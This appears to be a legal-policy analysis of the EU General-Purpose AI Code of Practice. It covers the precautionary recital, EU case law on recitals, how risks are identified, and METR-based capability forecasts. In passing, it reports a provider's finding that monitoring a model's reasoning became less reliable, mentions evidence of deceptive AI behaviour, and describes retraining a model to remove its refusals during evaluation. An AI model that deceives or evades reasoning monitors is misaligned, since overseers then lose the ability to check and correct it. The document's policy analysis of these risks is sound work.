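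Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, an article for Tech Policy Press, explains how much a provider can decide without breaking any rule. She argues that the Code names the stages at which a provider must disclose something but leaves the provider to define what is relevant, and that providers end up justifying criteria they set themselves. Two of her examples come from OpenAI's report on its model GPT-6 Astra:

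- When Astra refused a dangerous request during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. That choice risks overstating what Astra can do in order to avoid missing a real ability.
- OpenAI also reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment (its tendency to behave as intended), and said that it would accept no further loss of monitorability.

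Martino Lena writes about accountability, but her examples also suit an argument about precaution. In a single report on one model, OpenAI resolved one doubt cautiously and accepted the risk on the other. Lena says that both choices may be defensible, but that nobody obliged OpenAI to present them as choices, so outsiders have little to contest. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the steps at which such judgments arise, and that providers record their decision at each one. The Office could then compare providers, though they would still choose their own standards.

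*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* reviews earlier scholarship, including the criticism that the Act's duties amount to "risk theatre", which gives an appearance of strong safety governance while the real scope of systemic risk stays uncertain. In a July 2025 statement, the drafters worried that the AI Office lacked the capacity to follow trends at the frontier of AI, and wrote that doing so was "nobody's job" there. They asked for a technical foresight unit, and for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Recital (g) depends on somebody extrapolating those trends. If the Office cannot do it, it has to rely on the providers' extrapolations and has little to check them against.

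Defenders of the Code can reply that the provider's judgment is not final, because the AI Office can now run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. How far those powers correct the imbalance depends on the rules about who decides.

### Precaution without the science

This reading starts from the rule in *Pfizer* and *Monsanto* that an authority cannot act on a hypothetical risk. The Code can look loose by comparison. The four specified risks go on a signatory's list without evidence, and extrapolated adoption rates can help to add others. Timelines for reaching higher tiers may draw on surveys and on pooled forecasts from several providers. Recital (a)'s wording about "conclusively" ruling a risk out also comes close to the demand for proof of safety that the Court rejected in *Pfizer*.

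The same objection applies to some arguments for AI precaution. Druzin and colleagues note general agreement that the risk of extinction is "non-zero". Almost any product carries a non-zero risk, which is why the Court excluded hypothetical risks. Druzin and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. Such expert opinion is better than conjecture, but it does not explain how the harm would happen.

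Yoshua Bengio, one of the experts who led the drafting of the chapter, has drawn a similar distinction. Speaking as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, he separated what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, according to Gulf News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, and experts still disagree about the extrapolations. The panel's preliminary report said that policymakers need robust evidence, but that this evidence is struggling to keep pace with the technology, according to Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*. Bengio was not discussing the Code on either occasion, and he concluded that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A court applying *Pfizer* would give that conclusion little weight by itself and would look harder at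 the "growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour" that he mentioned alongside it.

This reading is weak because it treats all extrapolation as guesswork. The same UN report found that the complexity of the tasks AI can complete is doubling every four to seven months. Extending that measured trend a year ahead resembles the inference the General Court accepted when it let the Commission reason from tested uses of an insecticide to untested ones. The next step, from more complex tasks to a particular harm such as a successful attack on a power grid, is much more doubtful. A fair critic would therefore accept forecasts of capability but ask for better evidence on how capability leads to harm.

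The *Pfizer* limit protects a company against a public authority that wants to ban its product, whereas a forecast under the Code adds a risk to the signatory's own list, and the immediate result is more study. The objection is stronger later in the process, if a scenario with little data behind it leads a signatory to withhold a model.

According to ALLAI, Meta declined to sign because of concerns that the Code could harm AI innovation in Europe. That is a complaint about the burden of the rules, not about the quality of the evidence, which a provider that refused to sign might have been expected to dispute. "Precaution without the science" is therefore best treated as a reading that the text allows.

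### The European Group on Ethics

On 16 November 2026 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission on ethics, published a joint statement with the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The abstract does not name the precautionary principle, but some of its advice follows the same logic. It would let lower-risk applications move faster, but calls for stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. It also advises that safety and security remain "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI.

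The emphasis on reversibility is similar to the Court's reasoning about antibiotic resistance in *Pfizer*. The Code's tiers depend mainly on what a model can do. Under the advisers' test, it would also matter whether a company could withdraw the model, which it cannot do after publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work).

The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them. That supports the critics of provider-led assessment, although the abstract is about AI policy in general and does not assess the Code. Defenders of the Code could just as easily cite the advisers' endorsement of a "proportionate, risk-based approach".

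### Where the readings part

Four questions separate the readings:

- What legal effect does recital (g) have? If it has none, the case for precaution in practice must rest on the Measures alone. If it guides their interpretation, the AI Office can use it to read vague terms strictly. A signatory could then answer that a principle taken from EU law brings its limits with it, including the ban on acting against hypothetical risks.
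- Which evidence counts? Forecasts, expert surveys and scenarios can warn of a risk early, and they can also stand in for data that nobody has gathered. Much depends on whether the Code makes signatories test and support them.
- How must a signatory treat uncertainty, and how large must its allowance be? A margin with a minimum size would constrain a provider that wants to release a model. A provider free to choose any margin could choose one that changes nothing.
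- Who carries the burden while doubt remains? A signatory has to justify its release to the AI Office, which looks like the reversed burden of proof in pesticide law. But a pesticide maker needs an approval before it can sell, and a signatory judges its own case first.

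## Whether the precaution recital changes what providers must do

Recital (g) probably changes a signatory's duties only when the signatory lists the risks its model could pose. At that stage, it cannot ignore forecasts of adoption and capability merely because no harm has occurred yet. When the signatory later sets a safety margin or decides on a release, the AI Office can at most use the recital to choose the stricter of two readings that a Measure already permits. The case for a wider effect rests on other recitals and on how the EU courts have applied precaution to laws on genetically modified organisms.

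### What "Accordingly" covers

In recital (g), the word "Accordingly" links a general statement about precaution to a specific one about forecasts. Samwald and colleagues used the same structure in other recitals. In recital (a), "Accordingly" links managing risk over a model's lifecycle to the quality of the methods a signatory should use, and in recital (c), "Therefore" links proportionality to the degree of scrutiny. Each principle has its own consequence, and the consequence of precaution concerns only the identification of risks. If the drafters had wanted precaution to govern mitigation or release too, they could have used the wording of recital (a), which covers "the entire model lifecycle".

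On its face, recital (g) is a rule about which evidence a signatory must consider. The rule is mild, because forecasts "should be taken into account", and a signatory can consider a forecast and then give it little weight. It still adds something to the Measures. Under Measure 2.1, a signatory compiles its list of possible risks partly from information that does not depend on the model. Measure 3.1 lists eight example ways to gather that information. Forecasting is only one of them, and the trends mentioned there are mostly technical, such as computing power and algorithmic efficiency.

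Suppose a few hospitals use software built on a signatory's model, and the number doubles every six months. The signatory searches the literature and incident databases and finds no record of harm. Under Measure 3.1 alone, it could arguably stop there and leave the risk of many hospitals failing at once off its list. Recital (g) makes that hard to defend, because growth in use is the kind of evidence it mentions. The signatory may still decide the risk is not systemic, but it has to consider the growth first.

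The opposing argument is that "Accordingly" introduces one consequence, not necessarily the only one, because the general sentence gives precaution an "important role" without confining it to a step in the process. That is a fair reading, but it does not by itself give signatories anything more to do, because the sentence does not say what the role requires.

### What EU courts let a recital do

*Nilsson* (C-162/97, 1998) is the leading case on the limits of recitals in EU legislation. The Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding legal force and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the provisions of the act. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (C-136/04, 2005), the Court added that a recital cannot justify an interpretation clearly contrary to the wording of those provisions. The Court had already held in *Casa Fleischhandel* (215/88, 1989) that a recital may help to explain a legal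 rule but cannot itself be one.

If the same limits apply to the Code, they would settle many disputes about recital (g). Suppose a signatory has found a risk acceptable, with a safety margin, and the AI Office objects that one test result is still in doubt. The Office could not use the recital to demand that the signatory withhold the model, because Measure 4.2 lets a signatory proceed once it has properly determined that the risks are acceptable. The Office would have a stronger argument that the margin was not "appropriate" for a risk with such poor data, because "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and the recital can legitimately help to interpret it.

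The Code has many open-ended terms. A signatory develops an "appropriate" number of risk scenarios, restricts or withdraws a model "as necessary", and must act early if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that a risk will soon become unacceptable. A wide reading of recital (g) would make such terms stricter when data are scarce. It could not add a minimum margin or a deadline, since no Measure contains one to interpret.

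### The argument from purpose

The best support for a wide reading is recital (i), which favours purposive interpretation (reading a text according to its aim). On this view, if a Measure has two possible meanings, the AI Office should choose the one that reduces risk more, and scarce evidence is another reason to do so.

However, the purpose named in recital (i) is assessing and mitigating risk, not precaution. The recital also says that signatories should resolve doubts about Appendix 1, the Code's catalogue of risk types, sources and specified risks, in good faith by looking at the probability and severity of harm and at the Act's definition of systemic risk. Appendix 1 guides identification, the only step where recital (g) has a stated consequence. Even there, the drafters chose the ordinary components of a risk estimate to settle doubts about meaning. When nobody can estimate the probability,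 signatories have to rely mostly on severity, which is the closest recital (i) comes to a precautionary rule.

Recital (i) also ties the Code's interpretation to AI Office guidance on the Act, so the Office's own reading may matter more than the recitals. According to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), the Office told signatories in July 2026 that it would accept marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements on evidence and procedure. These clauses typically let a provider judge its model by the risk it adds to what is already available. The Office also said that post-release monitoring data on how people use a model can inform several steps of the risk assessment.

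A precautionary reading would produce this sort of strict interpretation, but recital (i) is enough to support it without recital (g). The report of a meeting with signatories may not count as "guidance on the AI Act" either. Still, the article argues that such meetings show, well before the first fines, which interpretations will prevail, and providers would be unwise to ignore them.

### "Conclusively ruled out"

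Recital (a) has the most demanding language on doubt in the preamble. Signatories recognise that their measures will "often" have to match the state of the art or better. A less advanced method is enough only where it has "conclusively ruled out" the risk. If a model cannot write working code at all, for example, a basic programming test may be enough to exclude some kinds of cyberattack. Few models with systemic risk are that limited. For the others, a poor score on a simple test will rarely be conclusive, because the testers may not have brought out the model's full ability.

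The recital sets a standard of diligence, not the proof of safety that the Court rejected in *Pfizer*. A signatory that cannot conclusively rule out a risk has to use better methods, but it does not have to withhold the model. If some risk remains after it has used those methods, it may still judge that risk acceptable. The state of the art is also a relative standard, because the best available test for a new kind of risk may still be poor, and recital (f) makes the same point about the field's methods in general.

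Measures 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 require "at least state-of-the-art" model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation, with no exception for a simpler method that answers the question. A signatory that relied on recital (a) to use a basic test would therefore be using a preamble to depart from an operative provision, which *Nilsson* forbids. The AI Office might well tolerate this in an obvious case, but the signatory could not count on that.

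Recital (a) matters more where the Measures are vague. Measure 5.1 requires "appropriate" safety mitigations, which must be sufficiently robust against attempts to defeat them, but it does not mention the state of the art. Read with recital (a), "appropriate" will often mean at least the state of the art. Recital (a) therefore probably has more practical effect than recital (g) on a signatory choosing between a cheap filter and a better one.

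### Proportionality as a limit

Recital (c), on proportionality, has a firmer legal basis than recital (g) because it rests on Article 56(2)(d) of the AI Act. That provision requires a code's measures for assessing and managing systemic risk to be proportionate to the risks and to take their severity and probability into account. Interpreting the Code to require disproportionate measures would conflict with the article that authorises codes.

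Precaution and proportionality need not conflict, since in EU law a precautionary measure must itself be proportionate. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) combined the two in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They adopted the usual proportionality test and applied it by calling for more stringent measures for "higher risk tiers or uncertain risks of severe harm". On this approach, uncertainty about a severe harm is a reason for more scrutiny, and a signatory could not cite a lack of data as a reason to do less.

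Article 56(2)(d) permits this approach because it lists severity separately from probability. A signatory might know that its model will occasionally give users bad medical advice, at a well-measured rate and with mostly minor consequences. It might also suspect that the model could help someone make a pathogen, but have no usable estimate of how likely that is. Proportionality does not require it to spend more effort on the medical advice just because that risk is better measured. But the argument depends on a credible account of how the severe harm would happen. Without one, a signatory could be made to treat any imagined catastrophe as its most urgent risk.

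### Laws that give precaution a firmer place

Directive 2001/18, on releasing genetically modified organisms into the environment, includes the precautionary principle in its operative text. Article 1 sets the directive's objective "in accordance with the precautionary principle", and Article 4(1) uses the same words when it obliges member states to take all appropriate measures to avoid harm to health and the environment. An annex applies the principle to risk assessments. A recital adds that authorities must take the principle into account when implementing the directive.

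*Confédération paysanne* (C-528/16, 2018) shows how a court can use such a text. The directive exempts organisms produced by mutagenesis, a way of altering genes that breeders had long carried out with radiation or chemicals. Newer techniques can target particular genes. A French farmers' union and eight other associations argued that the exemption should not cover organisms made with the newer techniques, and the Court of Justice agreed.

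The Court thought the general reference to mutagenesis did not settle which techniques the legislature had meant to exempt. It therefore relied on recital 17, which describes the exempt techniques as ones with a "long safety record". It also reasoned that a broader exemption would not respect the precautionary principle. Advocate General Bobek had advised the Court to exempt new techniques that met the directive's existing conditions. His disagreement suggests that the judgment is close to the limit of what a recital can do. The judgment is consistent with *Nilsson* only if one accepts that the directive's text was already open to more than one reading.

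The AI Office could use the same technique on the Code's exemptions. For example, Measure 3.5 exempts signatories from giving external evaluators free access to a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. If few people have tested either model for the risk in question, the Office could read the exemption narrowly and require solid evidence of similarity. But the Court could base its reading on precaution in the directive's articles, while the Office would have only recitals.

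The EU's main chemicals law, Regulation 1907/2006 (REACH), is closer to the Code because companies do much of the assessment. Article 1(3) makes manufacturers, importers and users responsible for ensuring that their substances do not harm health or the environment, and says the regulation's provisions are "underpinned by the precautionary principle". That statement creates no separate duty but works through other provisions, such as the requirement to register data on a substance before selling a tonne or more of it a year. But it is in an article rather than the preamble, so a court can interpret those provisions in light of a provision of equal rank.

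### Whether these methods fit a voluntary code

In *Nilsson* and *Confédération paysanne*, the Court was interpreting legislation, whose recitals are evidence of what the legislature intended. The Code, by contrast, was drafted under chairs and vice-chairs who describe themselves, in a statement reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, as independent experts appointed by the Commission. Its recitals are closer to the opening clauses of a contract, in which the parties record shared assumptions, except that the AI Office is not a party and each company decides for itself whether to sign.

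The Code also has less legal force than some accounts suggest. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that Article 55(2) lets providers "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, but that the presumption of conformity under Article 40(1) covers only harmonised standards, the technical standards whose references the EU publishes in its Official Journal. This is the better reading of the Act, and it contradicts CSET and *Regulating AI Agents*, which say the Code carries that presumption. The Commission once had the power to give a code general validity across the EU, which would have brought the Code closer to legislation. The Digital Omnibus deleted that power on the grounds that codes "have limited legal effect".

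The Commission cannot fine a signatory for breaching the Code itself. It would have to find a breach of the Act, probably of Article 55, and the signatory would defend itself by showing that it had followed the Code. The recitals would then help judges decide what the Measures required. But EU law requires a clear and unambiguous legal basis for a penalty, as the Court held in *Könecke* (117/83, 1984), so a fine that depended on a wide reading of recital (g) would be vulnerable to challenge.

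The Commission could instead rely on the precautionary principle directly when it interprets Article 55. In *Artegodan* (T-74/00, 2002), the Court of First Instance described precaution as a general principle of EU law that requires the competent authorities to act against potential risks to health, safety and the environment. Because this approach would not depend on recital (g), it would also cover companies that never signed the Code, such as Meta. However, the principle as stated in *Artegodan* is addressed to authorities. It could influence how strictly the Commission supervises providers, but it is a weaker basis for telling a company how to conduct its own assessment.

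Recital (g) has at most an indirect effect on companies that have not signed the Code. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code informs how the Commission assesses their alternative approaches. A company that ignored adoption trends might therefore have to explain why. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Code as a placeholder until harmonised standards exist, and estimates that this will take three years or more. The recital's influence could end when those standards are adopted, unless they include something similar.

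### A Commission publication on interpreting the Code

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, applies the usual methods of legal interpretation to Commitment 8 of the Code, which covers who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. It starts with the ordinary meaning of the words (literal interpretation), then moves to the surrounding text and related law (systematic interpretation) and the purpose of the provision (teleological interpretation). It also uses general principles of EU law, especially proportionality and *effet utile*, the idea that a provision should have practical effect. The resulting recommendations include a detailed checklist for allocating responsibilities.

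The EU's publications catalogue lists the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), the Commission department that includes the AI Office, as corporate author and names no individuals. This makes the report an official publication, but not necessarily the Commission's legal position. Its abstract resembles that of a research study, with a research question and recommendations, and the catalogue entry does not present it as formal guidance. Signatories should probably treat it as a good indication of how officials approach the text, but the AI Office remains free to take another view.

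If the literal, systematic and teleological methods of interpretation apply to Commitment 8, they should apply to the rest of the Code too. For recital (g), the literal and systematic methods favour the narrow reading, because "Accordingly" leads only to identification and neighbouring recitals have consequences of their own, while the teleological method favours a wider reading. *Effet utile* also supports the narrow reading in a way that matters to providers, since the sentence on forecasts would have almost no effect if signatories could treat forecasting as optional. The abstract mentions proportionality but not precaution, which is unsurprising in a report about company governance.

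### How the text changed between drafts

CDT (2024), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, objected to the list of risks in the Code's first draft, published in November 2024. It said the list favoured catastrophic risks without clear evidence that current or imminent models made them significantly worse than existing technologies did. It called "loss of control" broad, vague and the subject of academic speculation. The final Code still requires every signatory to assess the risks of loss of control, cyber offence and CBRN weapons, so on these risks the drafters did not accept CDT's demand for evidence first.

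The third draft's main document does not mention the precautionary principle in its seven drafting principles or the nine clauses of its preamble. But that document covered the whole Code, and the detailed safety Measures were in a separate section. ALLAI complained that a condition in earlier drafts undermined the precautionary principle in the recitals, which suggests that the principle was already in the safety text before the final version.

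Changes to the surrounding text affect precaution more clearly. The third draft's Commitment on identification would have had signatories select risks "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". The final Commitment 2 requires them to identify the systemic risks stemming from the model. The final wording is more precautionary, because under the draft a company with little data could easily have decided that a risk was not significant enough to study. The Act's definition of systemic risk still requires a significant impact on the Union market, so significance remains part of the test.

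Other changes went the opposite way. Under the third draft's preamble, providers remained responsible for assessing and mitigating systemic risks even where the Code had gaps. The final chapter has no such clause, though Article 55 leads to the same result. The final recital (c) also omits the sentence on stricter measures for uncertain risks of severe harm, perhaps only because it was an instruction to the drafters. EU courts consult preparatory documents when a text is unclear, but signatories agreed only to the final version. A company could fairly object if the AI Office held it to a sentence that the drafters had left out. The Office would have a stronger basis in Article 56(2)(d), under which severity counts alongside probability.

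## Evidence that does not come from testing the model

Recital (g) has its clearest effect when a signatory decides which risks to assess. The signatory may not have tested the new model by then, so it has to work from published research, past incidents, forecasts, and the opinions of experts and users. The Code's term for most of this is "model-independent information", which is "not tied to a specific model" but can inform risk assessment for several. Measures 2.1, 2.2 and 3.1 cover how a signatory gathers and uses this information.

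### Compiling the list of risks

Under Measure 2.1, a signatory starts with the five broad types of risk, from public health to society as a whole. Appendix 1.1 adds examples that the signatory "will draw upon", including major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, threats to democratic processes and concentration of power. The signatory then makes a list for its own model, using model-independent information and what it knows about the model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses.

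A signatory must also take into account relevant information from the AI Office, from the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts that advises it, and from other bodies the Office has endorsed for this purpose. This gives the Office a simple way to deal with scarce evidence. If it published a forecast of how fast AI agents will spread in hospitals or banks, every signatory would have to consider it. But the Office would need staff to produce the forecast, and the drafters doubted it had them.

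The signatory then analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list. The three conditions in the Act's definition of systemic risk become "essential characteristics" in Appendix 1.2. One of them is that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources, such as a capability for long-term planning, a tendency towards discriminatory bias, or a large number of users. Finally, the signatory decides which risks are systemic.

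Suppose companion apps run on a signatory's model, and some psychologists worry that lonely users will come to depend on them. Public mental health is one of the examples in Appendix 1.1, so the risk belongs on the initial list. The risk grows with the number of users, and its effects could last for years. But a much weaker chatbot might cause the same dependence, so the signatory could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models and drop the risk without testing for it.

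### Four risks that need no evidence

The four specified risks do not go through this process. A signatory that searches thoroughly and finds nothing to suggest that its model could help anyone build a radiological weapon must still write scenarios for CBRN attacks, test the model and estimate the risk, though the lack of evidence can lower the estimate.

This is closer to the rules for products that need approval before sale, although it looks like a departure from the EU rule against acting on hypothetical risks. A pesticide's maker must study it even if nobody has shown that it is suspect, because the legislature has already decided that all pesticides need study. The drafters made a similar decision about four kinds of harm.

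Most risks to fundamental rights have to go through the identification process. Harmful manipulation is a partial exception, because its definition mentions capabilities that could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. For privacy, free expression or discrimination, the hardest condition to meet is usually that the risk be specific to the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* criticises that condition in the Act, because large-scale discrimination and hallucination can arise across a wide range of models and still cause widespread disruption. If many employers and lenders rely on one biased model, the same error recurs in hiring and credit decisions, however advanced the model.

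The arrangement requires the most evidence where evidence is often easiest to get. Researchers can count the biased decisions that people make with existing systems, but a catastrophe from loss of control has no precedent. *Regulating AI Agents* finds a similar imbalance in the wider regime. The Code requires extensive measures against misuse, but the Act does little to ensure that AI agents make fair decisions or that people share the benefits of AI agents fairly.

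The drafters can reasonably reply that the condition comes from Article 3(65), which a voluntary code cannot rewrite, and that under recital (d) other EU laws complement the chapter. Even so, a signatory can quietly drop a risk to fundamental rights. Its Model Report must describe how it identified risks of the five types, but no Measure expressly requires it to give a reason for each risk it rejected. The AI Office can ask for the signatory's records of "key decisions" if it notices that something is missing.

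### Irreversible harm

Appendix 1.2 also lists six "contributing characteristics", which inform the decision but are not conditions. They include whether the harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse, and whether it could happen quickly, set off further harms, or result from the actions of a few people.

In *Pfizer*, irreversibility was among the strongest reasons to act before the science was complete. Under the Code, irreversibility alone cannot put a risk on the list. A signatory could leave out a permanent harm that weaker models might equally cause, yet have to include a repairable two-day outage across thousands of companies. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* gives irreversibility a larger role by making it one of four criteria for systemic risk, alongside scale, collective harm and complexity.

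A signatory may still count irreversibility when it estimates how severe a harm would be, but irreversibility triggers a firm requirement only in the Code's rules on reporting incidents. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the shortest deadline in the chapter. This rule applies only after the disruption has happened, when it is too late for precaution.

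### Scenarios

Under Measure 2.2, the signatory develops "appropriate" scenarios for each risk it has identified, and decides how many to write and in how much detail. These scenarios shape the tests, since Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model in the relevant scenario.

If a cyber offence scenario involves a lone amateur, evaluators may feel safe trying only the prompts and free tools an amateur would use. A scenario with a well-funded criminal group requires more, perhaps including retraining the model to remove its refusals. A signatory that knows little about who might attack could therefore assume a weak attacker, run an undemanding test and get a reassuring score. The general duty to use state-of-the-art elicitation limits this problem, but evaluators still have to decide which attacker to imitate.

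### Eight ways of gathering information

Measure 3.1 lists eight methods. If the signatory in the companion-app example keeps dependence on its list, it could use them as follows:

- Web searches might find forum posts by users who say they have stopped seeing friends.
- Literature reviews would cover research on loneliness, addictive design and earlier chatbots.
- Market analyses would show what rival models can do, such as remembering a user for months.
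- Reviews of training data could reveal whether the model learned from manipulative conversations. (The Code's own example is signs that someone has tampered with the data.)
- Incident databases and other historical records might contain cases of users who came to harm.
- Forecasts of general trends could show how cheap such apps will become and how many people will use them.
- Interviews or panels with psychiatrists could establish what dependence looks like in its early stages.
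- Interviews, surveys and consultations with lay people, including vulnerable groups, could bring out effects that no researcher has studied yet.

EU courts leave the scientific assessment to experts, so the Code calls for a wider search for evidence than the courts require. But the Code introduces its eight methods with "using methods such as" and joins the last items with "and/or", so a signatory does not have to use them all. How widely and deeply it searches must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", which is an awkward standard because the search is partly meant to show how serious the risk is.

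The signatory searches for this information twice, first broadly when it compiles its list and then more closely for each risk it has identified. Measure 3.2 also requires the information to inform the design of the model evaluations. If the forum posts describe dependence that develops over weeks, evaluators should simulate long relationships, because testing single answers would miss it. If the search misses a problem, the tests will probably miss it too. The main protection against this is the requirement that evaluations include open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for behaviour nobody predicted.

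### Strict rules for tests, loose rules for everything else

Samwald and colleagues set far more detailed standards for model evaluations than for the information that guides them:

| | Model evaluations | Model-independent information |
|---|---|---|
| Method | At least state of the art | Breadth and depth "appropriate" for the risk |
| Quality | Internal validity, external validity, reproducibility | No specific criteria |
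| People | Teams with technical and subject expertise, and usually independent external evaluators | No specific requirements |
| Time | Enough to do the work competently, with at least 20 business days as the usual guide | No specific requirement |

Internal validity means that a result is accurate for the test setting, external validity that it is informative about behaviour outside that setting, and reproducibility that others can obtain the same result. No comparable standards apply to a literature review. A signatory could have a product manager do one in an afternoon, and the AI Office would have to argue that this was not "appropriate".

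The Office would have some support in the Glossary for objecting to a superficial review, because "appropriate" is defined there as suitable and necessary for the purpose, through best practice, the state of the art or something better. But the Glossary also defines best practice as what providers of these models accept, so a superficial review may qualify if all of them do superficial reviews.

EU law requires more of an authority than the Code requires of a signatory. Under *Afton* and *Pfizer*, an authority needs the most reliable and recent research and independent expert advice. The Code comes closest to this standard on recent data, because a signatory must update its Model Report if new developments suggest that its assessment is materially inaccurate. It falls furthest short on independence, because the signatory's own staff may choose the literature, select the experts and write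 the forecast.

Exact standards would be hard to write, because an expert interview can't be reproduced the way a benchmark can. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes a deeper difficulty, which Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario call the "convergence problem". Computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists can legitimately identify systemic risks in incompatible ways, and regulators have no principled way to make them agree. The Code could still require signatories to record what they searched for, which sources they rejected, and how accurate their earlier forecasts had been. These records wouldn't resolve the disagreements, but they would let the AI Office see them.

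### A worked extrapolation

The Code prescribes no method for the extrapolation that recital (g) recommends. Data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, show how much the result depends on the method. METR gives models tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work alone.

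Suppose a signatory's best model has a time horizon of 12 hours, about what METR estimated for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The signatory has set its next risk tier for cyber offence at 40 hours, a figure invented for this example. If horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, reaching the tier takes log₂(40 ÷ 12), or about 1.74, doublings, so the wait is about 1.74 times the doubling time.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave three doubling times, depending on how far back the trend goes:

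| Trend fitted to models released since | Doubling time | Time to reach 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 88.6 days | about 154 days |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | about 227 days |
| 2019 | 196.5 days | about 341 days |

The tier is therefore about five or eleven months away, depending on the trend's starting year. Even for the trend since 2023 alone, METR's confidence interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which puts the tier 186 to 280 days away.

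The timeline estimates in a signatory's Framework are an example of evidence that does not come from testing the model. Measure 1.1 allows a range or a probability distribution, so a signatory could estimate "five to eleven months" if it explained its assumptions. But no Measure requires it to prepare for the earliest date in the range.

The Code's regular reviews are slow by comparison. On the fastest trend, the signatory would reach the tier about four weeks before its first six-monthly Model Report update. It could skip that update if it were going to release a more capable model in less than a month. The Framework assessment is due every 12 months, by which time the signatory would have reached the tier on all three trends.

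Regardless of these intervals, a new model needs a full assessment before release, and so does a deliberate change to an existing model that calls for a Model Report update. The Framework assessment must also consider how the signatory expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. On all three trends, the 40-hour model would arrive within that period.

The forecast matters most for preparation. Safeguards for a higher tier take time to build, and a signatory that plans for 341 days could have the model 187 days before the safeguards are ready. It would then have to hold back a finished model or persuade itself that the existing safeguards were good enough. Planning for the early date is the smaller mistake if the forecast is wrong, because the signatory has only finished its safeguards too soon.

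### How far the numbers can be trusted

METR corrected its method on 3 March 2026 because a penalty term in its statistical model had made the curves relating success to task length too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 already includes the correction. The doubling times hardly changed. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg of METR's results up to April 2026 shows a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days for the whole series. At those rates, the tier is 224 or 327 days away.

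The starting point is much less certain than the trend. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7. From that lower starting point, reaching the tier would take 324 days at the January doubling time of 130.8 days, about three months longer than from 12 hours.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, reaches a similar conclusion. It allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the signatory means its tier to represent 40 hours of real human work, an error that large could put the tier anywhere from 70 to 384 days away at the same doubling time. If the signatory defines the tier on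 METR's own scale, the error mostly cancels out because it shifts the current and future scores alike.

A signatory using METR's January tasks could not confirm that it had reached the tier. None of those tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Since the Code requires tiers to be measurable, the signatory would need longer tasks of its own. METR has been extending its tests. The full title of its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks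 that required judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

A steady doubling time is an assumption, and recent evidence challenges it. METR also studied progress inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If growth in time horizons sped up equally, the fastest estimate of the doubling time would fall from 154 days to about 77. This extrapolation is very uncertain. METR's range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

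Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such extrapolations greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He cites OpenAI's data on its internal tasks, where the length of task that AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. In his view, benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark.

Naam's objection is strong for office work and research, but probably weaker for cyber offence. An attacker can choose the target and usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, so hacking resembles a benchmark task more than most jobs do. A signatory assessing the risk of cyber offence should be slower to discount the benchmark trend than an employer planning its staffing.

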